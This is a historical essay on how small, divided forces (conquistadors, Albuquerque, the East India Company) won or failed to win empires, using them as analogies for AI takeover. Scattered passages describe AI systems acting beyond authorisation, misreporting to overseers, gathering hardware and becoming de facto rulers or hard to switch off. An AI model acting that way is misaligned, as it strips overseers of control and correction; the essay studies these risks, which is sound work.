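Pizarro reached Cajamarca in November 1532 with 168 men, just after Atahualpa's side had won the civil war. He invited Atahualpa to a meeting, ambushed his largely unarmed attendants and took him prisoner. Atahualpa's army was nearby but did not attack, apparently because his commanders feared for his life. Atahualpa paid an enormous ransom in gold and silver, and from captivity he ordered the death of Huáscar, whom the Spaniards might have used against him. The Spaniards still executed Atahualpa in 1533.

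Huáscar's supporters in Cusco, the capital, welcomed the Spaniards as allies against Atahualpa's generals. Peoples whom the Incas had conquered, such as the Cañari and the Huanca, supplied troops, porters and food. Pizarro installed Manco, a half-brother of Huáscar and Atahualpa, as emperor and governed through him for a time.

In 1536 Manco escaped, raised a very large army and besieged Cusco for about ten months. Fewer than 200 Spaniards and a larger number of indigenous allies held the city. Manco's forces destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not take Cusco. His army gradually shrank as soldiers lost heart or went home to their fields. He withdrew to Vilcabamba, in the forested mountains to the north-west, and founded a smaller Inca state there.

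By then the Spaniards were close to war with each other. Diego de Almagro, Pizarro's business partner, had reached Cajamarca only after the ambush. He and his men received about 20,000 pesos from a gold treasure of more than 1.3 million. The Crown later gave him a territory to the south of Pizarro's, but the boundary was unclear and both men claimed Cusco. Almagro led an expedition to Chile, found little of value and returned in April 1537 as Manco's siege was failing. He seized Cusco and imprisoned two of Pizarro's brothers. The Spaniards then fought each other, with interruptions, for eleven years.

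| Year | Conflict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1538 | The Pizarros against Almagro | The Pizarros won and executed Almagro |
| 1541 | Almagro's followers against Francisco Pizarro | They killed him in his house in Lima |
| 1542 | A royal governor against Almagro's son | The governor won and executed the son |
| 1546 | Gonzalo Pizarro against the king's viceroy | Gonzalo's army won and killed the viceroy |
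| 1548 | A royal envoy against Gonzalo Pizarro | The envoy won and executed Gonzalo |

Gonzalo, one of Francisco's brothers, revolted over new laws that would have prevented conquistadors from leaving their encomiendas to their heirs. Many encomienda holders supported him, and he controlled Peru for about two years. The king's envoy, Pedro de la Gasca, arrived with pardons and the news that the king had withdrawn the most hated provision. Most of Gonzalo's army deserted to la Gasca at the start of the final battle. Gonzalo lost mainly because his followers preferred la Gasca's offer to a risky rebellion.

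The Inca state at Vilcabamba outlasted all these men. Spanish troops and their indigenous allies captured it in 1572, forty years after Cajamarca, and executed the last emperor, Túpac Amaru.

### Why the infighting did not undo the conquest

Kokotajlo is astonished that the conquistadors could conquer empires while betraying one another. He asks why no local ruler allied with one group of Spaniards against another and prevailed. He tentatively suggests that the Spaniards had some advantage in diplomacy, but mainly that they were united in the ways that mattered.

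Local rulers tried to exploit divisions among the Spaniards. Moctezuma made contact with Narváez, but Cortés defeated Narváez before anything came of it. Almagro negotiated with Manco in 1537, failed to reach an agreement and backed Manco's half-brother Paullu as emperor instead. Some of Almagro's supporters took refuge with Manco after their side lost. In the mid-1540s they murdered Manco, apparently in the hope of a royal pardon.

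The murder suggests what the Spaniards had in common. They fought over who would receive the encomiendas and governorships, and these had value only if Spanish rule continued and the king recognised the holder. A conquistador on the losing side therefore usually had more to gain from making peace with other Spaniards than from helping an Inca emperor back to power. He could often change sides without much penalty, as Narváez's men did. (The Crown's part as arbiter comes up again with the failed conquests.)

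The Spaniards were also lucky in the timing of their infighting. Cortés's fight with Narváez was over in a night, and the worst fighting among the Spaniards in Peru began after Manco's siege had failed. If Almagro had seized Cusco in 1535, Manco might have faced a Spanish garrison too weak to hold the city.

The Spaniards' opponents were even more divided. Restall, in a passage quoted by the study guide SuperSummary, writes that four years of Inca disunity gave the Spaniards enough native allies to survive in the region. Inca princes fought on both sides of the war between Almagro and the Pizarros, so the war killed Spaniards but also weakened the Incas.

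Spaniards also kept arriving from Panama, Mexico and Spain, drawn by news of the gold at Cajamarca. They replaced the men who died fighting Manco or each other, while Manco could not replace his losses in the same way.

A group of AI systems could survive infighting for similar reasons. It would help if they settled disputes quickly and if the losers' hardware could run copies of the winners. But AI systems may have no equivalent of the Spaniards' shared interest in Spanish rule. An AI losing to a rival could side with humans, while few conquistadors had as good an option in joining the Inca.

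### The dispute over disease

Kokotajlo argues that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world with only a tiny share of the world's resources and little prior knowledge of the place it invades. This can happen even when the force is disunited and its technology and strategy are only modestly better than its opponents'. His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

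Kokotajlo argues that equipment alone cannot explain these victories. He asks readers to imagine that Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, and he doubts that they would have conquered Mexico. He thinks the conquistadors also had more experience of this kind of encounter, since Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done while the Incas knew nothing of it. Some military historians think the difference in weapons and tactics was much greater than he allows. Horses, steel and disciplined formations had long been used in Europe and Asia, but the Aztecs and Incas had never faced them.

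Several readers, including the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, thought Kokotajlo had neglected disease. Europeans brought smallpox, measles and other infections to which people in the Americas had no immunity. An epidemic had set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited, and Barnett cited estimates that smallpox killed between 60% and 90% of the Inca population within a few years. He also pointed to Africa, where people had immunity to these diseases and Europeans conquered relatively little until the late nineteenth century.

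Kokotajlo answered that if disease had reduced the region's strength by 90%, his claim would shrink only tenfold. Instead of saying that a modest advantage lets a force conquer a region, for example, 10,000 times its size, he would have to say 1,000 times, which would still be remarkable. Barnett replied that a state may lose far more than 90% of its strength when nine people in ten die, because the survivors may have no commanders, no harvest and no working government.

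Kokotajlo also thought that the death toll at the time of the conquests was closer to half the population. He argued that the Black Death had been comparable and predicted, though he had not checked, that small bands of adventurers had not taken over European states after it. He noted that smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that Cortés already held Moctezuma before it arrived.

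The two men nearly agreed that the answer depended on whether local people would have allied with the conquistadors without the epidemics. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat to his essay that his conclusion held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". After reading three long histories, he withdrew the caveat and wrote that his original claims had been correct. He now put Cortés's chance of winning without the disease above 10%, and possibly above 50%.

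The histories he read support him best on Mexico. Tlaxcala joined Cortés in 1519, before anyone there had smallpox, because of its old quarrel with the Aztecs. But the final victory came after the epidemic, and a 10% chance is a weak precedent. The caveat seems right for Peru, where Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war that an epidemic had caused. One of the three histories was William Prescott's account from the 1840s, written long before most modern work on indigenous sources.

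A more basic problem with calling the Spaniards a small force that beat a large one is that the two armies may have been about equal. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés's side had between 80,000 and 200,000 warriors at the final siege, and the Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000. The question is then how roughly 1,000 Spaniards and their successors came to rule the people who had fought beside them.

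Kokotajlo suggests a version of this for AI, in which humans with AI advisers fight a war against other humans, rather than robots fighting humans. The side with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers. This scenario is closer to what happened in Mexico than the story of a few hundred men defeating an empire on their own.

### What the allies were promised and what they received

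The Tlaxcalans later said that Cortés had promised them freedom from tribute, a share of the spoils and control of some neighbouring cities. They had an incentive to claim this when they petitioned the king, so the exact terms are uncertain. Kokotajlo writes that the Spanish broke the treaties they had signed and took control of the whole region.

Tlaxcala did better than most. It kept some self-government through the rest of the sixteenth century as a recognised "Indian Republic", though its people had to keep arguing for it. Tlaxcalans also went on fighting in Spanish wars of conquest, from Central America to what is now the south-western United States.

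The Spaniards took over collecting tribute from many other cities. According to Country Studies' *Encomiendas*, most of the treasure of Tenochtitlan had disappeared, so Cortés studied the Aztec tribute records and paid his men with grants of towns and their people. Huber's *The spiral of spoils* (2022) describes a young nobleman who had joined the conquest at his own expense and received the district of Guachinango in 1522. Even some Spaniards felt cheated, and *Conquistadores en los tribunales* examines a lawsuit that one of them, Francisco de Vargas, brought against Cortés.

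In Peru, the Cañari who settled in Cusco won exemption from tribute. The Huanca lords recorded on knotted cords what they supplied to the Spaniards, and later sued in Lima for repayment. The Spaniards crowned Manco but gave him little power, and he rebelled within three years.

The allies misjudged what the Spanish wanted, but their mistake was understandable. Carballo explains that a dominant city in central Mexico usually demanded tribute from the cities it defeated but did not try to run their politics, religion or economy. The Tlaxcalans could reasonably expect that a victory over Tenochtitlan would leave them free, and perhaps dominant themselves. Spain, however, was building an empire that it would control directly. The allies also had the usual difficulty of holding a partner to its promises.

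The Spaniards' native allies did not lose everything at once. Restall writes that when Tenochtitlan fell, Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala were in a position to dominate the region, and Mexico was very far from under Spanish control. In a 1524 letter to the emperor Charles V, which appears in University of Texas Libraries' *Exploitation of Indigenous People*, Cortés said that the Spaniards could not survive in the country without native help. When he had Cuauhtémoc executed in 1525, the Spaniards and their allies still did not fully control central Mexico.

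For several years, the allies could probably have driven the Spaniards out if they had acted together. But epidemics kept killing them, more Spaniards kept coming, their old rivalries continued, and each city could hope to do better than its neighbours by staying on good terms with the Spaniards. By the time the allies understood the new system, a joint revolt was much harder. People who relied on AI systems to defeat a rival could make the same mistake. They might still be able to switch the systems off when the war ended, but find it harder to do so each year.

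### The conquests by the four tests

The Spaniards and their allies defeated the strongest states in the Americas, but neither state was at full strength. The Aztecs lost one subject city after another to the Spanish side, and smallpox struck them in the middle of the war. The Incas had just finished a civil war. The conquerors also faced far less than the combined power of the world's governments, so the two cases show that a coalition can win regional supremacy, which is well short of a decisive strategic advantage.

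Spanish rule lasted about three centuries but took decades to secure. Restall counts 26 years of campaigns in and around the former Aztec Empire after 1521, and Vilcabamba held out until 1572. Observers in 1525 could not have been sure that Spanish rule would survive.

The coalition needed little coordination. The indigenous allies needed a common enemy and enough confidence in victory to join the siege of Tenochtitlan, and tens of thousands of them could leave for weeks without ruining it. Rival Spanish companies needed even less coordination with each other. The fighting itself required more, and the ambush at Cajamarca and the defence of Cusco depended on small groups who obeyed orders. Neither conquest shows that people can win without any command.

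Most of the gains went to the Crown and a minority of Spaniards. Other Spaniards killed several leading conquistadors, and the Crown never let Cortés govern Mexico for long. In 1541, Francisco Pizarro complained in a letter to his solicitor at court that he would "be left the governor of sandflats". Almagro's followers killed him that June. The indigenous allies, who had supplied most of the fighters, received a few privileges but came under Spanish rule.

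## Portuguese fleets and chartered companies in Asia

Europeans who sailed to Asia in the time of the conquistadors met opponents with cavalry, cannon and far larger economies, and for two and a half centuries most European powers there controlled little more than ports and islands. Between 1757 and 1849, the East India Company, an English trading company, conquered most of India. Most of its soldiers were Indian, and its directors in London often opposed the wars that its employees started.

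### Albuquerque's ports

Afonso de Albuquerque governed Portugal's possessions in Asia for King Manuel I from 1509 to 1515. Manuel gave him ships and soldiers to seize the ports that controlled the Indian Ocean's trade routes, and so take the spice trade from Muslim merchants. Kokotajlo notes that Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and that in several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did.

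Albuquerque had royal backing, but other Portuguese commanders still disputed his authority. In 1507 he forced Hormuz, an island at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, to pay tribute to Portugal, but some of his captains then deserted him and he had to leave. When he presented a royal letter naming him governor, the existing viceroy refused to step down, and Albuquerque spent three months in custody. A nobleman arrived with a fleet and freed him, but later ignored his advice during an attack on the port of Calicut and died there.

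Albuquerque had more success at Goa, on India's west coast. Timoji, a privateer who served the Hindu kingdom of Vijayanagara, told him that the local sultan was ill and the region's sultanates were at war with each other. Albuquerque took the city in the spring of 1510, lost it within three months, and retook it in November with about 1,700 Portuguese and 300 Indian soldiers. Some of his ships belonged to a rival captain who was bound for Malacca, a rich port in what is now Malaysia. The next year Albuquerque took Malacca himself, over the rival's protests. Chinese merchants there lent him a ship for the assault, and other merchants asked for his protection instead of defending Malacca's unpopular sultan.

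Nobody ever completed the king's plan, though Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had done so by 1513 without help from plague or civil war. Albuquerque's attack on Aden, the port that guards the Red Sea, failed in 1513, and he regained Hormuz only in 1515. The Portuguese never closed the Red Sea route for long. Kokotajlo is right that Albuquerque had no help from plague, but local conflicts helped him at Goa.

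His limited aims explain much of his success. A few hundred men with a fort and supplies from the sea could hold a port, and inland rulers often preferred trading with the Portuguese to besieging them. Conquering the interior would have required far more soldiers than Portugal could send.

The king could not direct events from Lisbon either. In 1515 he replaced Albuquerque with one of Albuquerque's personal enemies. In March 1516 he wrote to put Albuquerque back in command of operations, but Albuquerque had died three months earlier.

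### What a company-state was

The Dutch and the English sent companies instead of royal governors. The historian Philip Stern coined the term company-state for a chartered trading company that also raised armies, made treaties and governed territory. According to Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, European rulers created them because they wanted the profits of distant trade but could not afford to conquer and govern across oceans. A charter cost rulers almost nothing. It gave merchants a monopoly and powers normally held by states, and left them to pay for the ships and soldiers.

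Earlier merchants had usually pooled their money for one voyage at a time, so a single shipwreck or fall in the price of pepper could ruin a venture. A company-state kept its investors' capital from one voyage to the next and could survive several bad years. It also provided its own protection and could use the same force against competitors. An early head of the Dutch company in Asia wrote that "trade without war or war without trade cannot be maintained." In 1621 his forces killed, enslaved or drove out most of the people of the Banda Islands, then the world's only source of nutmeg.

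Phillips and Sharman think the companies also managed distant employees better than the Portuguese Crown did. Portuguese officials served for three years, had no stake in the Crown's revenue and diverted as much as they could. The king still had to pay for defence, so his forces were short of money when the Dutch attacked in the seventeenth century. Kings who tried to copy the companies mostly failed because they would not give up control. In France, shares in the royal companies were so unattractive that nobles could buy them instead of paying fines.

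### The Dutch and English companies

In the late 1590s, Dutch merchants formed several firms to buy spices in Asia. Competition among them raised spice prices in Asia and lowered them in Europe. The Dutch government pressed the firms to merge, and in 1602 they formed the Dutch East India Company (VOC).

The VOC kept the old rivalries inside one organisation. Its six chambers, in Amsterdam, Middelburg, Delft, Rotterdam, Hoorn and Enkhuizen, each built ships and sold goods. A board of seventeen directors set common policy. Amsterdam had supplied more than half the capital but appointed only eight directors, so it could not outvote the others. On the scale of command set out earlier, the VOC was a binding agreement among competitors. It worked partly because the chambers shared the profits and partly because the government would not let them trade separately.

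The English East India Company, founded in 1600, had one board in London, the Court of Directors, but three centres in India, which historians call presidencies. Madras, Bombay and Calcutta each had a governor, a council and eventually an army. A letter from London took around six months to arrive, so the directors often waited more than a year for a reply, and by then the council might have fought a war and signed a peace treaty.

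The directors also let their employees trade within Asia on their own account. In *Between Monopoly and Free Trade*, the sociologist Emily Erikson describes this private trade as part of a wider pattern of decentralised decisions. Ships' captains went beyond what the Company allowed. According to Columbia Magazine, Erikson and Peter Bearman studied data from the logs of 4,572 voyages between 1601 and 1833 and found that captains who left their official routes to do business for themselves opened new markets and connected them. This gave the Company a better trading network than its directors could have designed from London.

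This evidence concerns commerce, and private trade had less benign effects on politics. An employee who made most of his money that way had reason to want cheap goods, low taxes and a friendly local ruler, and the Company's army could help him get them.

### Bengal, 1756–1765

Bengal, in the north-east of the subcontinent, was one of the richest provinces of the Mughal Empire, which had once ruled most of India. By the 1750s the emperor had little power outside Delhi, and Bengal's governor, the nawab, ruled almost independently.

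In 1756 the new nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, ordered the English to stop strengthening their fort at Calcutta. They refused, and in June he captured the city. The news reached Madras in August. Without waiting for instructions from London, the council there sent 900 European soldiers and 1,500 sepoys, Indian infantry trained in the European way, under Colonel Robert Clive, along with a squadron of the Royal Navy. Clive retook Calcutta in January 1757, and the nawab signed a treaty restoring the Company's privileges.

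The Company could have stopped there. But Siraj had made enemies at his own court, among them Mir Jafar, a senior general whom he had demoted, and the Jagat Seths, a family of bankers who handled much of the province's money. They wanted a different nawab, and Clive wanted one who would not side with the French. Clive and the plotters agreed that Mir Jafar would hold back his troops in a battle, take the throne and pay the Company very large sums.

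The plot nearly failed over the division of the gains. A merchant named Omichund, who had carried messages between the parties, threatened to expose it unless he received a large share. Clive had two versions of the treaty drawn up, a real one that left Omichund out and a false one that promised him the money. Omichund kept quiet, and after the victory Clive's side told him he would get nothing.

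The armies met at Plassey on 23 June 1757. Clive had about 3,100 men, 2,100 of them sepoys, and the nawab, Siraj, had about 50,000. Fear of an Afghan invasion had already drawn some of Siraj's troops away, and a large part of his army stood by under Mir Jafar and the other conspirators. Fewer than thirty men died on the Company's side. Siraj fled, and Mir Jafar's son soon had him killed.

The new nawab, Mir Jafar, gave Clive £234,000, a fortune at the time. He could not keep up the payments he had promised, so in 1760 the Company's council in Calcutta replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who gave the Company the revenue of three districts.

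Private trade then led to another war. The Company had an old right to export goods without paying customs duties, and its employees used this right for their own trade inside Bengal. Indian merchants, who still paid, could not compete. Mir Qasim protested, and when that failed he abolished the duties for everyone. This removed the employees' advantage, and in 1763 the council went to war and restored Mir Jafar. Mir Qasim suspected the Jagat Seths of helping the English and had the two heads of the family killed.

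Mir Qasim escaped west and allied with the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, and the ruler of Awadh, a large neighbouring state. At Buxar in October 1764, about 7,000 Company troops, some 6,200 of them Indian, defeated an allied army of perhaps 40,000. The Company's victory at Plassey had depended on treachery, but it won the hard battle at Buxar mainly through discipline and firepower. The allies also cooperated poorly. The ruler of Awadh had quarrelled with Mir Qasim over money and arrested him before the battle, and the emperor's men did little fighting.

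In August 1765 the emperor appointed the Company his *diwan*, or chief revenue officer, for Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, with at least 20 million people. The Company would collect the taxes, pay the emperor a fixed sum and give the nawab an allowance. Clive told the directors what to expect, in millions of rupees a year:

25.0 revenue − 6.0 civil and military costs − 4.2 to the nawab − 2.6 to the emperor = 12.2.

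He put the surplus at about £1.65 million. This estimate proved far too optimistic, because military costs rose and revenue fell short. But the Company now had an income that no other European company in Asia could match. Legally, the income came with an office under the Mughal emperor, and the nawab kept his title. Phillips and Sharman describe this flexibility as one of the main strengths of company-states, which could act as a ruler's vassal, partner or overlord, whichever suited local conditions.

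### A mostly Indian army

Sepoys made up about two-thirds of Clive's force at Plassey, and Indians made up about seven-eighths of the army at Buxar. The East India Company had roughly 18,000 soldiers in 1763 and more than 150,000 by 1805, the great majority of them Indian. Britain could not have sent so many men, and the Company could not have paid for such an army from trade.

The British East India Company used taxes from one conquered province to pay the soldiers who conquered the next. Indian bankers lent it money against future revenue, so it could pay its troops before the harvest. Soldiers joined largely because the Company paid more regularly than many Indian rulers did. Neither the soldiers nor the bankers had to support British rule. They only had to expect the Company to be solvent the next year, and they had more reason to expect this the more often it won.

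The Company still had to keep its army loyal. In 1766, about 200 European officers in Bengal secretly agreed to resign together after Clive cut an allowance they had received. Clive broke the protest by bringing in replacements from Madras and keeping the sepoys on his side. He could do this because each presidency had its own officers, and those in Madras did not share the grievance.

The AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario would grow similarly, by earning money to rent more hardware. But the Company had lawful authority to tax and could punish people who refused to pay. An AI system that only sold services would be in a weaker position, and a government could still forbid its citizens to deal with it.

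### Who decided to conquer?

The directors mostly wanted dividends, and they complained repeatedly that their servants in India started expensive wars without permission. In 1784 Parliament supported the directors and declared in law that schemes of conquest in India were "repugnant to the wish, the honour and policy of this nation". Richard Wellesley, who became governor-general in 1798, nevertheless conquered Mysore in the south and fought a major war against the Marathas, a confederacy that dominated much of central and western India. The Company's debts rose steeply, and in 1805 London replaced him but kept most of the territory.

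Anderson's *Push and Pull on the Periphery* finds that nearly a quarter of important territorial expansions by great powers began without authorisation from the capital. In his book *Inadvertent Expansion*, he explains that agents on the frontier seize territory because they know more about local conditions than the government does and feel local threats more keenly. Leaders at home then find it hard to give the territory back, because they have already spent resources on it, the public may admire the conqueror, and withdrawal looks humiliating. They are more likely to give it up if keeping it risks a serious war.

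Anderson's figures begin in 1816, so they do not cover Plassey, but he describes how the Company's forces conquered Sind, in what is now Pakistan, in 1843 without prior authorisation from London. The governor-general, Lord Ellenborough, told Queen Victoria that any sign of weakness would unite India against a foreign and unpopular government, and that "to exist we must continue to be supreme". The directors recalled him the following year, but Britain kept Sind.

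The presidencies also sometimes worked against each other. In 1775 Bombay agreed to help a claimant to the Maratha leadership in return for territory. Calcutta, which by then had legal authority over Bombay in matters of war, condemned the agreement and negotiated a different one. The directors in London then approved Bombay's original agreement. Bombay sent inland an army that had to surrender in January 1779, and Calcutta marched troops across India to help. The Company survived because revenue from Bengal could pay for Bombay's failed campaign.

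Nobody planned the whole conquest in advance, but several people planned large parts of it. The historian John Robert Seeley wrote in 1883 that Britain seemed to have acquired its empire "in a fit of absence of mind". This is true of the directors in the 1750s but less so of their agents. Clive told the British statesman William Pitt in 1759 that Bengal would be easy to take, and suggested that the state should do it because the territory might be too large for a trading company. Wellesley said that he wanted an empire.

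People who delegate work to AI agents could, like the directors, learn of a decision only after it has become hard to reverse. Faster communication would help. Anderson quotes a colonial secretary who complained, shortly before his subordinate conquered Zululand in 1879, "I cannot really control him without a telegraph." But Anderson adds that a telegraph is less useful if all the information sent over it comes from the agent. Faster communication would likewise be less useful with AI agents that report on their own work, unless their overseers could check those reports independently.

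Company officials disobeyed London but rarely wanted independence from it. They hoped to retire to Britain with their fortunes, and they relied on the navy for protection and on British law to secure their property. A misaligned AI may have no similar reason to avoid breaking with the humans it works for, which makes the company case less alarming than the AI case in this respect.

### Protection and debt

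Outside Bengal, the Company often gained control through contracts. An Indian ruler who feared a neighbour would agree to pay for a force of Company troops to protect him. This made him safer for a while, but he now depended on soldiers who took orders from the Company, and he might reduce his own army to save money. If he fell behind on the payments, the Company would demand the tax revenue of a district instead, which left him with less income for the next payment.

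After Buxar, the Company gave Awadh back to its ruler for five million rupees. It later stationed troops there at his expense, and the charges kept growing. In 1801 Wellesley made Awadh's ruler hand over about half his territory, and in 1856 the Company annexed the rest.

In the Carnatic, the region around Madras, private trade and public policy became hard to separate. The nawab, Muhammad Ali, borrowed huge sums at high interest, many of them from the Company's own employees. His creditors wanted him to have more land to tax, and some of them sat on the council that decided whether to conquer it for him. Their lending helped draw the Company into a war with the neighbouring state of Tanjore in the 1770s. The Company took over the government of the Carnatic in 1801.

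Rulers had good reason to hire Company troops. Many had a dangerous neighbour who might accept the Company's protection if they refused it. But the bargain became much worse for them as the Company grew stronger. This is another example of the commitment problem, because a weak trading company in 1750 could not guarantee that it would keep to its terms once it had become powerful, as it had by 1800.

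### Why wars between Europeans did not save Indian states

Local rulers could sometimes use one group of Europeans against another. In 1622 Persia allied with the English company and drove the Portuguese out of Hormuz, which Persia then kept. Persia was a strong state that wanted only the help of English ships, and its ruler did not need English soldiers to stay in power afterwards.

The results in India were usually worse. In 1746, during a war in Europe, the French captured Madras. Anwaruddin Khan, the nawab of the Carnatic, intervened on the English side, but a much smaller French force beat his army. This showed both companies that infantry trained in the European way could defeat a much larger army. After Britain and France made peace, the companies kept fighting through Indian allies, each supporting its own candidates in succession disputes. Muhammad Ali, the English candidate in the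 Carnatic, won the throne and then spent decades in debt to the people who had put him on it.

Rivalry between Europeans therefore gave Indian princes a choice of protectors, but it also gave each company a reason to raise more troops and find more allies. The choice disappeared once one company had won. Mir Jafar tried to balance the Dutch against the English only after he had helped the English, the stronger company, to power. In 1759 the Dutch sent troops to Bengal, probably with his encouragement, and the English defeated them within days of their landing. Two years later the British captured Pondicherry, the main French base in India.

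European allies were also unreliable because their governments had other priorities. Mysore fought the Company with French help in the early 1780s and did well, but France made peace with Britain in 1783 and withdrew its forces. In the next war, which began in 1790, the Marathas and the state of Hyderabad joined the Company against Mysore. By 1803 the Marathas were fighting the Company themselves. They had modern infantry under European officers, but many of those officers accepted British offers to change sides.

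Indian states came close to a common front in 1780, when Mysore, the Marathas and Hyderabad all opposed the Company. The Company divided them by returning a disputed district to Hyderabad and making a separate peace with the Marathas. It could borrow money, wait, and negotiate with its opponents one at a time, while each of them had to worry about what the others would do after the war.

Humans who allied with one AI system against others would be in a better position if, like Persia in 1622, they were strong enough on their own to end the alliance once it had served its purpose than if, like Muhammad Ali, they needed that AI's continued protection against the rest.

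### How far the companies prevailed

The Portuguese gained strategic ports but never controlled the states around the Indian Ocean. They lost Malacca to the Dutch in 1641 but held Goa until 1961. Albuquerque commanded a fleet under the king's authority, so his victories provide little evidence about groups without a unified command.

The English company defeated every major power in India, ending with the Sikh state in the Punjab in 1849. Phillips and Sharman write that it came to rule a fifth of the world's population, a much larger share than the conquistadors ever did. But the conquest took almost a century, and the company beat its opponents separately. It lost badly when it attacked the Mughal Empire in 1686–1690, while the empire was still strong. It also had the support of a powerful state. Royal Navy ships and a regiment of the British army took part in the campaign that led to Plassey.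 By the early nineteenth century the company had a decisive advantage within India, but not over Britain or the world as a whole.

The conquest did not require close agreement among the Company's leaders. Directors, governors and employees pursued different aims, and a decision made in Madras could commit people in London who had not heard of it. But the Company needed firm command at lower levels. Its soldiers obeyed officers, its councils controlled treasuries, and all three presidencies traded and borrowed under one name. The case supports the idea that a group can gain an empire without a master plan, but it gives much less support to the idea that a coalition whose members have no obligations to one another could do the same.

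Few of the Company's early allies kept what they had gained. Mir Jafar lost his throne, regained it and died in 1765 as a dependent of the Company. The Jagat Seths lost much of their business when the Company moved the treasury to Calcutta. When the emperor accepted Maratha protection and returned to Delhi in the early 1770s, the Company stopped paying him his share of Bengal's taxes. For a time, the Company's shareholders gained the most, along with those of its employees who survived the climate and went home rich.

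### The British state takes over

The government soon wanted a share of the Company's new wealth, and from 1767 the Company had to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year. It had also promised its shareholders higher dividends, and its costs in India were rising. A famine in 1769–70 killed a large part of Bengal's population, perhaps millions of people, while the Company went on collecting taxes. By 1772 it could not pay its bills and asked for help.

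In 1773 Parliament lent the East India Company £1.4 million and demanded more control in return. The Regulating Act created a governor-general in Calcutta with some authority over Madras and Bombay. An act of 1784 set up a Board of Control, through which ministers supervised the Company's political decisions. Parliament ended most of the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813, and in 1833 it stopped the Company from trading. The Company still governed India, but now largely as a contractor for the British state.

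The Dutch company lost its possessions to the state sooner. For most of the eighteenth century it spent more on governing its territories than it earned from trade, and by 1800 it was bankrupt. Phillips and Sharman argue that company-states had flourished because European governments were weak. During the nineteenth century those governments developed better tax systems and professional civil services, and no longer needed companies to run their empires.

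In May 1857 sepoys of the Company's Bengal army mutinied at Meerut, near Delhi, and the revolt spread across northern India. Most of the Bengal army rebelled or had to give up its weapons. Many of its soldiers came from Awadh and resented the Company's recent annexation of it, among other grievances. The Madras army and nearly all of the Bombay army, which recruited elsewhere, remained loyal, and troops from the recently conquered Punjab helped the British retake Delhi. The separate armies that had made the Company hard to control also kept it from losing all its soldiers at once.

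Parliament abolished the Company's rule in 1858 and transferred its territories and armies to the Crown. It could do this with a single act because the Company's charter, its directors and most of its officers' families were in Britain. Indian taxpayers continued to fund the shareholders' guaranteed dividend of 10.5 per cent until the government bought the shareholders out in 1874.

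## Failed conquests, the partition of Africa, and how far the historical comparison goes

Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque are famous because they won. If many similar expeditions failed, their victories are weaker evidence of what a small, quarrelsome group can do. Kokotajlo considered this objection and rejected it. He thought that three such conquests within a few decades, by people from one corner of Europe, were too many for coincidence, and that the conquistadors did not have a long list of failures. He had guessed from Cortés and Pizarro that a third case existed, went looking for it, and first learned of Albuquerque on the morning he began his essay.

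It was a good guess, but someone looking for a third conqueror is unlikely to notice the failed conquests, and the Spaniards had many. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro at Cajamarca, led more than 600 men into what is now the south-eastern United States in 1539. He found no emperor to take hostage and died there, and only about half of his men got out. The Portuguese also failed in China, where Chinese fleets beat them near Canton in 1521 and 1522.

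Kokotajlo is right that the two largest empires in the Americas both fell, but other invaders with the same weapons, and often the same experience, lost or failed to advance.

### The English company attacks the Mughals

In the 1680s Sir Josiah Child, the financier who ran the English East India Company, decided to win better terms in India by force. According to History Today's *Aurangzeb versus the East India Company*, ten ships left England with six companies of infantry and a commission from King James II. Three ships were lost on the way, and none of the officers ranked above lieutenant.

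The Company's people then pursued conflicting plans. London had ordered them to seize Chittagong, a port at the eastern end of Bengal. Job Charnock, who led the Company in Bengal, instead drove Mughal troops out of the river port of Hugli in October 1686 and stayed to negotiate, within easy reach of the Mughal viceroy's cavalry. The viceroy's army forced him down the river to an unhealthy island, where fever killed most of his remaining men. But his ships were cutting off the viceroy's customs revenue, and the two sides were discussing a compromise when Captain Heath arrived with two warships and 160 soldiers. Heath bombarded another port, decided against attacking Chittagong, and took all the English in Bengal to Madras, where the council was urging London to stop fighting.

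On the west coast, the Company's governor of Bombay seized Mughal ships. Farooqui's *When Mughals stopped East India Company’s Chittagong invasion, siege on Bombay* describes how the Mughals arrested the Company's merchants at Surat, their main port on that coast, and closed its trading posts in eastern India. In 1689 Sidi Yaqut Khan, an admiral in Mughal service, landed on Bombay island with 14,000 to 20,000 men and besieged the fort for more than a year. Many of the fort's soldiers deserted to him. The Company surrendered, and in 1690 the emperor Aurangzeb let it trade again in return for an apology, the governor's dismissal and a fine of 150,000 rupees, then about £15,000.

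Aurangzeb could probably have expelled the Company for good, but he let it stay because its trade was profitable and it seemed too weak to be dangerous. Sixty-seven years later, the Company won at Plassey. History Today attributes the change to stronger English forces and a less cohesive Mughal Empire. In 1686, English infantry had no effective bayonets and had too little light artillery to stop a cavalry charge. The Company's internal divisions made its defeat worse, but a united force of that size would probably have lost too.

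### Peoples without an emperor to capture

The Mapuche of southern Chile had no emperor or capital. At first they fought the Spaniards in large open battles and usually lost, but over the following decades they turned to raids and ambushes. In December 1598, about 150 raiders came across the Spanish governor asleep in an unguarded camp at Curalaba with more than forty captains. They killed him, and Spain lost more than half of its settlements in Chile in the general uprising that followed, according to Disi Pavlic's *Explaining outcomes of asymmetric conflicts revisited*.

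Historians often say that centralised societies are easier to conquer because an invader can capture or buy off their rulers. Disi Pavlic objects that most societies without kings also failed to hold out against Spain. He puts more weight on the Mapuche's change of tactics and on the Spaniards' difficulty in telling fighters from other people in a culture they did not understand. The Mapuche also formed regional military alliances and learned to use horses. *Rebel Horsemen of the Americas* (Cambridge University Press, 2009) describes how horses multiplied on the plains east of the Andes and how a neighbouring people traded them back across the mountains in huge numbers. The colonists could not reach those plains and had far fewer horses.

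The Mapuche did all this while epidemics were killing perhaps 80% of them. Disease clearly helped the Spaniards in the Americas, but it did not always decide the outcome.

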